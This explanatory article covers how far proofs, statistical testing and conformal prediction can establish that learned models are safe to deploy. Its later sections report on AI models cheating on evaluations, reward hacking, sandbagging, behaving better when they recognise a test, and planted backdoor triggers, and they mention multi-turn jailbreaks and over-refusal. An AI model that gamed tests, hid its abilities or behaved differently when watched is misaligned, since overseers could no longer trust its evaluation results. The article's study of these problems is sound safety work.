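# Theoretical understanding of machine learning models as a basis for safe deployment

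## What it means to know that a learned model is safe to deploy

In machine learning, a computer derives a program's behaviour from examples instead of a programmer specifying it. The result is a model, a mathematical function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a typed question, and returns an output, such as a label or an answer. Hospitals, carmakers and software companies use such models and must decide whether each one is safe enough to release. They mostly rely on trial-based engineering, in which they build a model, then test and correct it until it performs acceptably, without a theory that would have predicted the result. The alternative, so far only a partial one, is to base the decision on understanding, which means knowing from proofs, measured regularities or the model's internal workings how it will behave on inputs that nobody has tried.

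### How training produces behaviour that nobody wrote

Most of the models in question are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers in them. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe such a system by four components. The architecture is the arrangement of the operations, and its adjustable numbers are the parameters, written together as $\theta$. The data are examples, typically inputs paired with correct outputs. The task takes the form of a loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, a number that measures how badly the network does on the data. The learning rule changes the parameters so as to lower the loss, and its basic form is gradient descent:

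$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, showing how fast the loss rises as that parameter rises. The rule moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate $\eta$ scales the step.

A toy case shows the whole procedure. Suppose the model multiplies its input by $\theta$, the data is one example (input 2, correct output 6), and the loss is the squared error, $(2\theta-6)^2$. At $\theta=1$, the model returns 2, the loss is 16, and the slope of the loss is −16. With $\eta=0.05$, the first step takes $\theta$ to 1.8 and the loss to 5.76. The second takes $\theta$ to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. After enough steps, $\theta$ settles at 3.

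The model learned to multiply by three from an example that turns 2 into 6, without anyone programming that rule. Adding four also fits the example, but for an input of 10, multiplying by three gives 30 and adding four gives 14. The model learned to multiply because its architecture happened to allow only multiplication. A large network allows an enormous range of rules, and training selects one that does well on the examples, regardless of what it would do on other inputs.

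With real networks, the same procedure adjusts millions or billions of parameters. It rarely brings the loss to zero, according to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), and even zero loss on the training data does not guarantee zero loss on new images. The report also describes a classifier, meant to tell bears from dogs, that relied on snow in the background as critical evidence for bears, which works only as long as the bears in the pictures are standing in snow.

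A bridge designer knows the strength of steel and the weight of traffic, and can calculate the stress on each part and add a margin before construction begins. A conventional programmer can trace an output back to lines that somebody wrote for a reason, and can compare it with a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. According to the National Academies, the specification for a learned component is its set of training examples. That specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect an example for every possible input. Writing a better one by hand is also hard. For example, it is unclear how to state, in terms of pixels, that an image contains a car.

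Researchers with access to a network can record every parameter and every intermediate value, yet may still be unable to predict what the network will do. Simon and colleagues attribute this difficulty to complexity rather than opacity.

### Safe for whom, and on which inputs

Safety engineers treat "safe" as a relative term. Under definitions that the National Academies adapt from international standards, a system is safe when its risk, which combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, is below a level that society tolerates in that setting. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania led by Rajeev Alur, records that the participants had no single definition of safety but agreed that it depends on context. In one of their examples, a robot that spills water does little harm in a laboratory but may do a good deal in the home of someone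 who needs assistance.

A developer might want to claim that a model fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses. That is strict by the standard of image recognition. The best accuracy that a National Academies committee cites on ImageNet, a long-standing test of object recognition, is 97.0 percent, or 300 errors in 10,000. But the same committee gives one error in a billion as a common baseline for safety-critical systems, which is 100,000 times stricter than the developer's claim. A service with ten million uses a day could meet the claim and still fail almost 1,000 times a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on the consequences of a failure, which could range from a clumsy sentence to a missed tumour.

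The claim also contains the word "uses", and much hangs on it. The deployment distribution is the mix of inputs that a model meets in use. Developers estimate a failure rate on some other collection of inputs, the ones they had, and any difference between the inputs in training or testing and the inputs in use is a distribution shift. The National Academies trace such shifts to three causes:

- The training data may cover some conditions poorly, so that a system trained on clear pictures of stop signs struggles in harsh weather.
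- Developers may have trained the model in simulation because the dangerous cases are too rare to collect, and the simulation differs from reality.
- Cases that were rare in the data may become common, as when a hospital for military veterans adopts a system trained on a university hospital's patients.

The last of these can make the example claim false even if the model doesn't change. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model fails once in 20,000 uses on ordinary patients and once in 500 on patients with an unusual condition. If 2 percent of patients have the condition, the overall rate is about 0.9 in 10,000 and the claim is true. At another hospital, where 20 percent have it, the rate is 4.4 in 10,000. Real cases are less simple. The National Academies report that models trained on images from particular MRI scanners lose accuracy on images from other machines, and racing drones that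 had beaten a human champion lost easily to the humans once the organisers changed the track slightly.

### Kinds of guarantee

From here on, "guarantee" means a claim about a model's behaviour that follows from stated assumptions, either with certainty or with a stated probability. A good test score becomes a guarantee only when someone adds the assumptions that connect the test to how the model will be used.

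The claim about 1 in 10,000 uses is an average-case claim, meaning it concerns the rate of some outcome over a distribution of inputs. A worst-case claim holds for every input in a stated set. A model can do well on average and still fail on particular inputs. For example, by changing many pixels very slightly in a photograph of a school bus, researchers made AlexNet, the network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, label the bus an ostrich, although people see no difference between the two pictures. Such a change would hardly ever arise by chance, so it barely affects the average, but the average doesn't measure the risk from an attacker who can choose the input.

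Worst-case claims also have limits. A proof that no alteration below a certain size changes a photograph's label doesn't show that the label was correct, and it doesn't cover larger changes, such as those caused by fog. Designers of a system that faces attackers need worst-case claims at least for the inputs an attacker could produce. A claim about average performance may be enough when no one is trying to make the system fail and single failures are tolerable.

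Guarantees also differ in when they become available. *Formal guarantees in machine learning, statistics, and optimization* (Bach, 2022) separates guarantees about a training algorithm from guarantees about the prediction function it produces. A guarantee made before training might be that, given enough data from a certain class of distributions, the algorithm will come close to the lowest error any predictor could reach. A developer would then know before paying for training that the result would be good. But such guarantees depend on unknown quantities, such as how smoothly the right answer varies with the input.

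Theorists also cannot simply drop the assumptions. Bach presents a "no free lunch" theorem for problems with two possible labels and infinitely many possible inputs. Under this theorem, for any learning algorithm, there is some distribution on which its error approaches the best achievable error as slowly as one chooses. Any guarantee made in advance about learning therefore depends partly on an assumption about the world.

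A developer can check a claim about a finished model without knowing how training produced it. The developer runs the model on fresh examples and counts the errors. The examples must come from the deployment distribution, and nobody can have used them to build the model. This evidence is available only after training and applies only to that model, so the developer has to check again after retraining.

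### Four questions to ask of any guarantee

The same four questions apply to proofs, statistical tests and studies of a network's internals.

1. What is claimed? "Fails" needs a definition that two people would apply in the same way. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its perception system had wavered between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, which delayed the braking. One could count that as several wrong labels, as one late braking decision or as one death, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean something different each time.
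2. For which inputs? The answer may be a distribution ("scans from these three hospitals") or a set ("every image within this distance of that one"). "Uses" on its own is neither.
3. On which assumptions? Typical ones are that the test inputs were a random sample of future inputs, that the human labels were correct, and that users won't change their habits once the system is in place. Some of these can be checked beforehand. Whether next year will resemble this year cannot.
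4. With what confidence? A proof holds with certainty if its assumptions do. A claim based on a sample can be wrong through bad luck, so it comes with a second number, which people easily confuse with the failure rate. "Fewer than 1 in 10,000, with 95 percent confidence" means that the method behind the claim would yield a false bound at most 5 times in 100. The first figure describes the model and the other describes the evidence.

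With all four questions answered, the example claim might read: we are 95 percent confident that the model misses a visible fracture in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases on scans drawn from these three hospitals as they operate now, provided that the sample was random and the radiologists' labels were right. This claim is much narrower than the original, but a hospital can at least find out whether it applies.

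### The "alchemy" dispute of 2017

Machine learning researchers have long disagreed about how much understanding a developer should have of a model before releasing it. The dispute became public in December 2017 at NIPS (now NeurIPS), the field's main conference, where Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht had won the test-of-time award for their 2007 paper "Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines". Rahimi, then at Google, said in the acceptance speech that machine learning "has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017).

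Part of the talk's evidence was that merely changing the order in which a computer added up its numbers could lead gradient descent to a drastically different solution. The talk also criticized batch normalization, a widely used technique that rescales values inside a network during training. Practitioners valued it because it worked, but they could not explain why it did. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), published within days, Rahimi and Recht conceded that one of their examples of instability came from a software bug. They were not asking anyone to slow down, and they explained that they had not meant "alchemy" as an insult. They wanted "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories", by which they meant controlled experiments like a physicist's instead of trying things until a benchmark score goes up.

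Yann LeCun, then at Facebook and a pioneer of neural networks, called the charge insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics and the airplane before aerodynamics. Theorists, he said, prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it has become useful. He also complained that researchers had abandoned neural networks for over ten years, although the networks worked, because nobody could prove that their training would converge. He compared using only methods that have a theory to looking for lost car keys under the street light after dropping them somewhere else.

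LeCun's best example is the steam engine. James Watt improved it decades before Sadi Carnot analysed, in 1824, how much work any heat engine could yield. If engineers had waited for that theory, Carnot would have had little to study. Quanta Magazine (2021) sided with LeCun, calling the laws of thermodynamics perhaps the best illustration of deep theory growing out of practical tinkering.

The example of flight supports his argument less clearly. The Wright brothers flew before anyone had a mature theory of the wing, but they succeeded partly by building a wind tunnel and measuring the lift of a series of small model wings, which is nearly what Rahimi and Recht asked for. They also accepted a risk that no passenger would accept now. Commercial jets reached a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights in 2022, which the National Academies attribute to decades of rigorous engineering.

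The other side's examples are things that strangers must rely on. Bridges are the clearest example, because engineers do the calculations before anyone uses the bridge. But those calculations depend on including the right forces. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State met the accepted calculations for steady wind loads, yet it collapsed in a moderate gale in 1940, four months after it opened, because those calculations left out how wind could make the deck twist.

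A drug can be tested without a theory of how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone explained its mechanism, and regulators still judge drugs mainly by clinical trials and statistics. They do not accept "it seemed to work" as evidence. Thalidomide, a sedative sold from 1957, left thousands of children with malformed limbs before its makers withdrew it in 1961. They had never properly tested its effects in pregnancy. A theorist's blog post, Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), compared cryptography before its modern mathematical foundations to alchemy. The comparison is strong because a cipher has opponents who search for the one input that breaks it.

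LeCun seems right that useful inventions can come before their explanations, and a rule against unexplained methods would have deprived the field of its most successful one. But his examples don't show that the public was safe in the meantime, and steam boilers kept exploding through much of the nineteenth century. His reply leaves Rahimi and Recht's demand largely unanswered, because they wanted better evidence first and theorems second. The example of aspirin suggests that good evidence can be enough without a known mechanism, as long as the people in the trial resemble the people who will take the drug.

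The quarrel is over, but the practice it concerned has changed less than one might expect. Simon and colleagues, who believe a scientific theory of deep learning is on its way, wrote in 2026 that people still train networks by methods found "largely through trial and error".

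## How much safety testing alone can establish

Testing can give a developer a statistical guarantee about a model, even one found by trial and error. If the finished model handles 30,000 new cases without a failure, elementary statistics gives an upper limit on its failure rate at a stated level of confidence. The limit depends on assumptions about the tests, and several of those assumptions are doubtful for today's language models. Establishing failure rates as low as those aircraft designers work to would also take an impractical amount of testing.

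### The zero-failure bound

Let $p$ be the unknown probability that the model fails on one case from the deployment distribution. If the tests are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the chances of the next, the probability of passing all $n$ of them is

$$(1-p)^n \le e^{-pn}$$

Now let $\delta$ be the risk of error that the developer will accept. If $p$ were $\ln(1/\delta)/n$ or higher, a clean record would have a probability of at most $\delta$. A developer who does see a clean record can therefore claim, with confidence $1-\delta$, that

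$$p < \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

At 95 percent confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\ln(1/\delta) = \ln 20$, which is about 3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three: if $n$ tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests with no failures. If the test plan allows one failure, the same claim takes about 47,000 tests, and if it allows two, about 63,000.

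Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99 percent increases the number of tests needed from 30,000 to about 46,000, but showing that the failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. The operator of a service with ten million uses a day would need 30 million tests without a failure to claim, with 95 percent confidence, that it will average fewer than one failure a day.

Engineers who build machines that run continuously count hours of operation instead of uses. To claim fewer than one failure in a billion hours, they would have to watch the system run for about 3 billion hours without a failure. On one machine, that would take some 340,000 years. Ten thousand machines running at once would need 34 years, provided nobody changed the design in the meantime.

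### Flight software and driverless cars

The one-in-a-billion target is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. That figure is for one system, and each aircraft is likely to have many.

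They preferred to state the limit in Bayesian terms, as what an observer should believe after seeing the evidence. If an observer with no prior opinion about a program sees it run for $t$ hours without failure, the odds are even that it will run for another $t$ hours without failure. To have even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must first see the program run for a billion hours without failure.

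In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a stricter target, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Software that just meets this target fails on average once every ten billion hours. Testing a single copy until its first failure would take about 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. A reliable estimate of the failure rate would take longer, because one failure is poor evidence about a rate.

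Fixing bugs as testing finds them does not avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli examined reliability growth models, which use a program's past failures and repairs to estimate its reliability after repair. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to less than 0.001 after the sixth. They extended that trend to a system that receives one input a minute and can be tested at a thousand times its normal speed. To reach one failure in a billion hours, testers would have to remove 17 bugs, and finding the last would take about 42 years.

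Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so later repairs do little to improve reliability. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing for its strictest class of software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that another part of the standard describes ultra-high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate this way.

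Kalra and Paddock applied the argument to public policy on driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND. They asked how far such cars would have to drive to show how their safety compares with that of human drivers. In the United States in 2013 there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The distances in the table are for 95 percent confidence, and the times assume 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

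| Event counted | Show a rate no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | Measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20 percent | Show a rate 20 percent below the human one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 11 billion miles (500 years) |
| Reported injuries | 3.9 million miles (2 months) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |
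| Reported crashes | 1.6 million miles (1 month) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

The figure of 275 million miles also comes from the rule of three. Average human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over that distance, so seeing no deaths would be informative. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent takes many more miles because it requires about 96 deaths. The distances in the last column give an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. If the cars were only 5 percent better than people, that distance would rise to 215 billion miles.

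In the 2025 thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. The contributor calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but putting 100,000 cars on public roads is deployment, and the public would bear the risk while the evidence was being collected.

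Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has since reported 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, close to RAND's smallest figure for deaths. It reports 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. This is strong evidence about serious crashes, although it comes from the company itself. It doesn't settle the question about deaths, which Waymo groups with serious injuries in that figure, and it covers five urban areas without appreciable snow. These data also didn't exist when Waymo first had to decide whether to remove the driver. The company describes them as a check after deployment and bases each release on a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence.

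### What prior knowledge can save

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may know, for example, that its design is simple or that its predecessor ran for years without trouble. Bayesian statistics lets them combine such knowledge with test results, but the conclusion may then rest on an optimistic assumption instead of on the tests. Conservative Bayesian inference can limit this risk. The engineers commit to one modest statement of belief, and the calculation uses the least favourable probabilities consistent with it.

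Suppose they believe with probability $\theta$ that the system never fails on the inputs in question. In the least favourable case, all the remaining probability sits just above the failure rate $p^*$ that they want to rule out. After $n$ clean tests, their confidence that the true rate is no higher than $p^*$ is then at least

$$\frac{\theta}{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-p^*)^n}$$

Suppose the failure rate must be below 1 in 10,000 and engineers want to be 95 percent confident of this after testing. If they start out 90 percent sure that the system is perfect, they need about 7,500 tests instead of 30,000. If they start out 50 percent sure, they still need about 29,400. At 10 percent the number rises to about 51,400, because they then believe the system is probably not perfect. Engineers who don't assume perfection, but are 90 percent sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, need about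 8,300 tests.

Prior confidence in a system can reduce the amount of testing needed, but only if the observer is nearly convinced already. Littlewood and Strigini gave the extreme example of an observer who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only a thousand. That observer essentially has to believe in those odds before the test begins.

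The prior belief must be about the failure rate of this system in this use, and it needs evidence other than the tests, such as the developer's track record. If a method has produced $n$ successes in $n$ projects, an observer who started without an opinion should expect the next project to succeed with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$, which is about 92 percent after ten successes. But this assumes that the new project is similar to the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini noted that nobody had a convincing measure of similarity between software products. Similarity is even harder to judge for a neural network that is ten times larger than its predecessor and has new abilities.

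Littlewood and Strigini thought in 1993 that proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but added that proofs could not yet do so for any problem. In their 2011 paper, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they recommended treating good engineering practice as evidence for the probability that a program is perfect, and keeping this separate from claims about its failure rate. They also corrected readers who had credited them with a fixed limit on the reliability that can be demonstrated, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands, explaining that the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

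They remarked in 2011 that fast computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. The doubt was now less about the number of tests than about the equipment that runs them and the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether an output is correct. This applies well to language models. A laboratory today can put a million questions to a model, but whether the bound of three in a million holds depends on what the questions were, who marked the answers and how the model was chosen for testing.

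### Tests that resemble use

Many safety tests consist of a single message and a single reply, although people mostly use language models in conversation. Cisco measured how often attackers got a model to produce something it should have refused. With one message, the success rate ranged from 2.19 to 64.91 percent, depending on the model. With several messages, it ranged from 7.89 to 88.30 percent. The order of the models also changed, so the safest model on the single-message test may not be the safest in conversation. Cisco sells security products for AI systems and therefore has a commercial interest in reporting high rates, but that interest would less easily explain the change in order.

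Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a related criticism of its own field in a research paper of 13 November 2026. According to Business Standard, the company warned that a user can approach a harmful request gradually. In one of its examples, the user presents a romance scam as help for a recently widowed relative who wants to meet someone financially secure. Each question looks harmless, and only the whole conversation reveals the target. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company as saying that a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth".

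Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and respond to each answer, and failing the whole conversation if any reply in it is inappropriate. The failure rate then applies to whole conversations instead of single replies. If each reply had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, about 1 in 500 conversations of 20 replies would include a harmful one. This method also assumes that the second model's conversations cover the ones real users will have, which they may not.

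### Deciding what counts as a failure

For years the usual measure of a language model's safety was how often it refused harmful requests. Anthropic objects that a model could get a perfect score by refusing every question about suicide, yet leave a person who mentions it without help. Refusing is often wrong in biology and computer security too, because the same question can come from a student or an attacker. Anthropic therefore wants developers to count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers.

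Someone also has to grade the answers, and with 30,000 of them, developers increasingly use another language model to do it. Anthropic lists known biases in such judges toward longer answers and toward models from the judge's own developer, and it describes judges that pass a harmful answer because it includes a warning. If the judge catches only half of the failures, a clean record of 30,000 tests supports an upper bound of 1 in 5,000 on the failure rate, instead of 1 in 10,000. A judge that wrongly flags 1 good answer in 1,000 will also raise about 30 false alarms in 30,000 tests, and people must check each one before they can call the record clean.

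The result of a test can depend heavily on how it is scored. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, encountered an extreme case in June 2026 with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR expresses ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated in some trials, and the same set of trials gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. METR did not consider these figures robust. Counting cheating runs as failures lowers the estimate, counting them as successes raises it, and leaving them out changes the mix of tasks it is based on. More trials would reduce the statistical error in each figure but wouldn't show which figure to use.

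This was a test of ability, but safety tests have the same weakness. Anthropic warns of reward hacking, in which a model passes a test without showing the behaviour the test was meant to measure. This can happen when the questions are predictable, when the model can access the answers, or when the grader rewards superficial compliance.

### Independence and repeated tuning

Test writers often produce thousands of cases by varying a few hundred. Suppose a model passes 30,000 cases, made up of 300 situations with 100 wordings each. If failure depends entirely on the wording, the developer may have nearly 30,000 independent tests. If a model that fails on one wording of a situation fails on all of them, the developer has only 300, which support a failure rate no higher than about 1 in 100. The effective number of tests is somewhere in between, and the developer can't work it out from these results,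 because without any failures they can't see whether failures cluster by situation.

Designers rely on independent errors when they add a second model to check the first. If each model misses 1 problem in 10,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same problem once in 100 million, a rate too low to confirm by testing the pair. Engineers tried this earlier with programs written by separate teams. According to Littlewood and Strigini, experiments found that reliability improved, but by far less than independence would imply. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, the other is more likely to fail on it too. Butler and Finelli argued that no experiment can establish independence at very low failure rates, because it would take as long as the tests it was meant to replace. Independence seems a poor assumption for two language models trained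 on much the same text.

The bound also fails if the developer has used the tests to build or choose the model. Suppose 20 candidate versions each have a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000. Each has a 5 percent chance of passing 30,000 fresh tests, so the chance that at least one passes them all is 64 percent. A developer who knows how many versions were tested can correct for this by dividing $\delta$ by 20, which raises the requirement to about 60,000 tests per version. Developers can also use fresh examples as a calibration set to adjust a system in a controlled way, but this requires a separate mathematical analysis. Informal tuning, in which a team reads the failures, adds similar training examples and runs the same tests again, is harder to correct for. After a few rounds, passing every test may show little more than that the model has learned the tests. The same happens by accident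 when test questions are posted online and end up in the training data.

Littlewood and Strigini observed that a repair can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in the repaired program is to run it for a long time without failure. In conventional software a programmer can at least see which lines changed, but the usual repair for a language model is more training, which can alter any of its parameters. In principle, then, the tests the model passed before the repair no longer count.

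### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave better because someone is testing it, a practical problem known as evaluation awareness. Makers of aircraft software never had to consider this problem. A model trained on a great deal of text about AI testing may detect that a scenario looks artificial, and this can change its answer.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported an experiment on training models not to act covertly, for instance by hiding relevant information from the user. Across 26 kinds of test, OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions in 13 percent of cases before the training and 0.4 percent after it. But the models' written reasoning before answering often mentioned that the situation might be a test. The researchers found that increasing a model's awareness of being tested made covert actions rarer, and reducing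 it made them more common. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better recognition of tests, so the 0.4 percent figure is not a reliable estimate for real use.

The concern has persisted with later models. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the company's alignment assessment was. It saw a risk that evaluation awareness had weakened the results and pointed to some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that the ways of measuring this are imperfect. The report also discusses sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

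Suppose a model passes all 30,000 of its safety tests, but recognises 90 percent of them as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 3,000 are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested, and they support an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on its failure rate. If it recognises all of them, the clean record supports no claim about real use. Researchers can count how often a model's reasoning mentions a test, but the count will be too low if the model recognises some tests without writing so. More realistic tests help, and evidence from inside the model would too, if researchers could read it reliably.

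### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

The zero-failure bound uses only whether each test passed or failed. Testing a language model provides more information than that, because the model chooses its words partly at random. A query that produced a harmless answer might have had a one-in-a-thousand or a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a harmful one, and the difference matters when millions of people use the model.

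*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) presents a method for using test results to forecast rare unwanted behaviour in deployment. The method estimates each test query's elicitation probability $q$, which is the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour in reply to that query. This can be done by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest value, on the scale $-\ln(-\ln q)$, rises by roughly the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The method therefore fits a straight line to the highest test values and extends it to the number of queries expected in use.

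To illustrate the extrapolation with invented numbers, suppose the worst of 100 queries produces the behaviour with probability $q = 10^{-6}$, and the worst of 1,000 with probability $q = 10^{-4}$. Then $-\ln q$ has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. If it keeps falling by this factor with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 queries will produce the behaviour about 0.2 percent of the time, and the worst of a million about 6.5 percent of the time. Yet a tester who had sent each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

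The researchers checked such forecasts against larger samples, for behaviours that included giving instructions for dangerous chemicals. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86 percent of the misuse cases. That margin is wide, but the forecast can still help a company judge whether a behaviour will appear in the first week of use or practically never. The company could not have learned this just from seeing no failures in 900 tests.

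Extrapolating beyond the test data requires additional assumptions. The straight-line trend has to continue beyond that data, and the users' queries have to resemble the test queries, which they won't if attackers are searching for the worst one. The method also needs near misses to extrapolate from, and a behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger may provide none. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone who controls a model's training can plant behaviour that no efficient test will find.

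## Controlling a model's error rate without looking inside it

The tests described so far measure how often a finished model fails. A developer can also use a similar set of fresh examples to adjust the model's output so that it is wrong at a rate chosen in advance. The main technique is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in the late 1990s. It replaces the model's single answer with a set of answers large enough to contain the right one in, say, 90 percent of cases. The developer does not need access to the model's parameters, and the rate holds even for a bad model, although the sets may then be too large to be useful.

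### The split-conformal algorithm

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains it with an image classifier that gives each possible label a probability.

1. Set aside $n$ labelled examples that played no part in training. They form the calibration set.
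2. Choose a score $s(x,y)$ that is high when $y$ looks like a poor answer to the input $x$, going by the model's output. For a classifier, the score can be 1 minus the probability that the model gives to label $y$.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate $\alpha$. Compute the score of the correct answer in each calibration example, sort the scores, and let $\hat{q}$ be the $k$-th smallest, where $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up.
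4. For a new input, return every answer whose score is no higher than $\hat{q}$:

$$C(x)=\{\,y : s(x,y)\le \hat{q}\,\}$$

With 999 calibration examples and an error rate of 10 percent, $k$ is $1{,}000\times 0.9 = 900$, so the 900th smallest score becomes the threshold. If that score is 0.85, the system returns every label with a probability of at least 0.15. For a sharp photograph, the model might give "squirrel" a probability of 0.96, so the set would contain only that label. For a blurred one, it might give "squirrel" 0.45, "marten" 0.35 and "fox" 0.18, and the set would contain all three.

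### Why ranking is enough

The guarantee assumes only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card changes the odds for the next. Exchangeability is therefore a weaker assumption than independence. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) builds the whole theory on it.

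Place the new case's score among the 999 calibration scores, and assume there are no ties. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks. It has a probability of 900 in 1,000 of being among the 900 lowest, and in exactly those cases it is no higher than the threshold, so the set contains the correct answer. In general the probability is $k/(n+1)$. Since rounding up adds less than 1 to $k$,

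$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\big(Y\in C(X)\big) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

Statisticians call this probability the coverage. In the example, average coverage lies between 90 and 90.1 percent.

The argument does not depend on the model's architecture, its training or the meaning of the score. If the scores were random numbers, all ranks would still be equally likely, but a classifier with 1,000 possible labels would return about 900 of them each time.

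Very low error rates still require many labelled cases. A target of 1 in 10,000 takes at least 9,999. That is a third of what the zero-failure bound requires at 95 percent confidence, but the conformal claim is weaker because it is an average over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn.

The developer has only one calibration set. For a given set, the true coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters $n+1-l$ and $l$, where $l$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down. With 999 cases this is Beta(900, 100), which has a standard deviation of just under one percentage point, so coverage usually lies between 88 and 92 percent. With 99 cases the range is roughly 83 to 95 percent. Developers with 999 cases who want 95 percent confidence that their system reaches 90 percent coverage must use roughly the 915th score instead of the 900th, and accept larger prediction sets.

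### Other kinds of error

Many tasks have no single right answer that a set either contains or misses. A program that outlines tumours in medical images, for example, can miss part of a tumour. Conformal risk control covers such cases. The developer picks a loss, here the share of tumour pixels missed, and a setting $\lambda$ that makes the program more cautious as it rises, here by marking more pixels. The method chooses the lowest $\lambda$ at which the average loss on the calibration set, $\hat{R}(\lambda)$, satisfies

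$$\hat{R}(\lambda)\le \alpha-\frac{B-\alpha}{n}$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss. For a target of 10 percent, a maximum loss of 1 and 1,000 calibration images, the program must miss no more than 9.91 percent of tumour pixels on the calibration set. The expected loss on the next image is then at most 10 percent. A doctor would still want to know how the loss is distributed, because missing a tenth of every tumour and missing one tumour in ten entirely give the same average.

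The proof requires a loss that never rises as $\lambda$ rises. Learn then Test, a related method by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, drops this condition. For each candidate setting, it uses the calibration data to test the hypothesis that the true loss is above the target, and it keeps only the settings for which it rejects that hypothesis. It also corrects for the number of settings tested, as a developer must when choosing among 20 versions of a model. The developer can then claim, with 95 percent confidence for example, that the setting chosen using their own calibration set meets the target.

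### Deleting doubtful claims from a language model's answer

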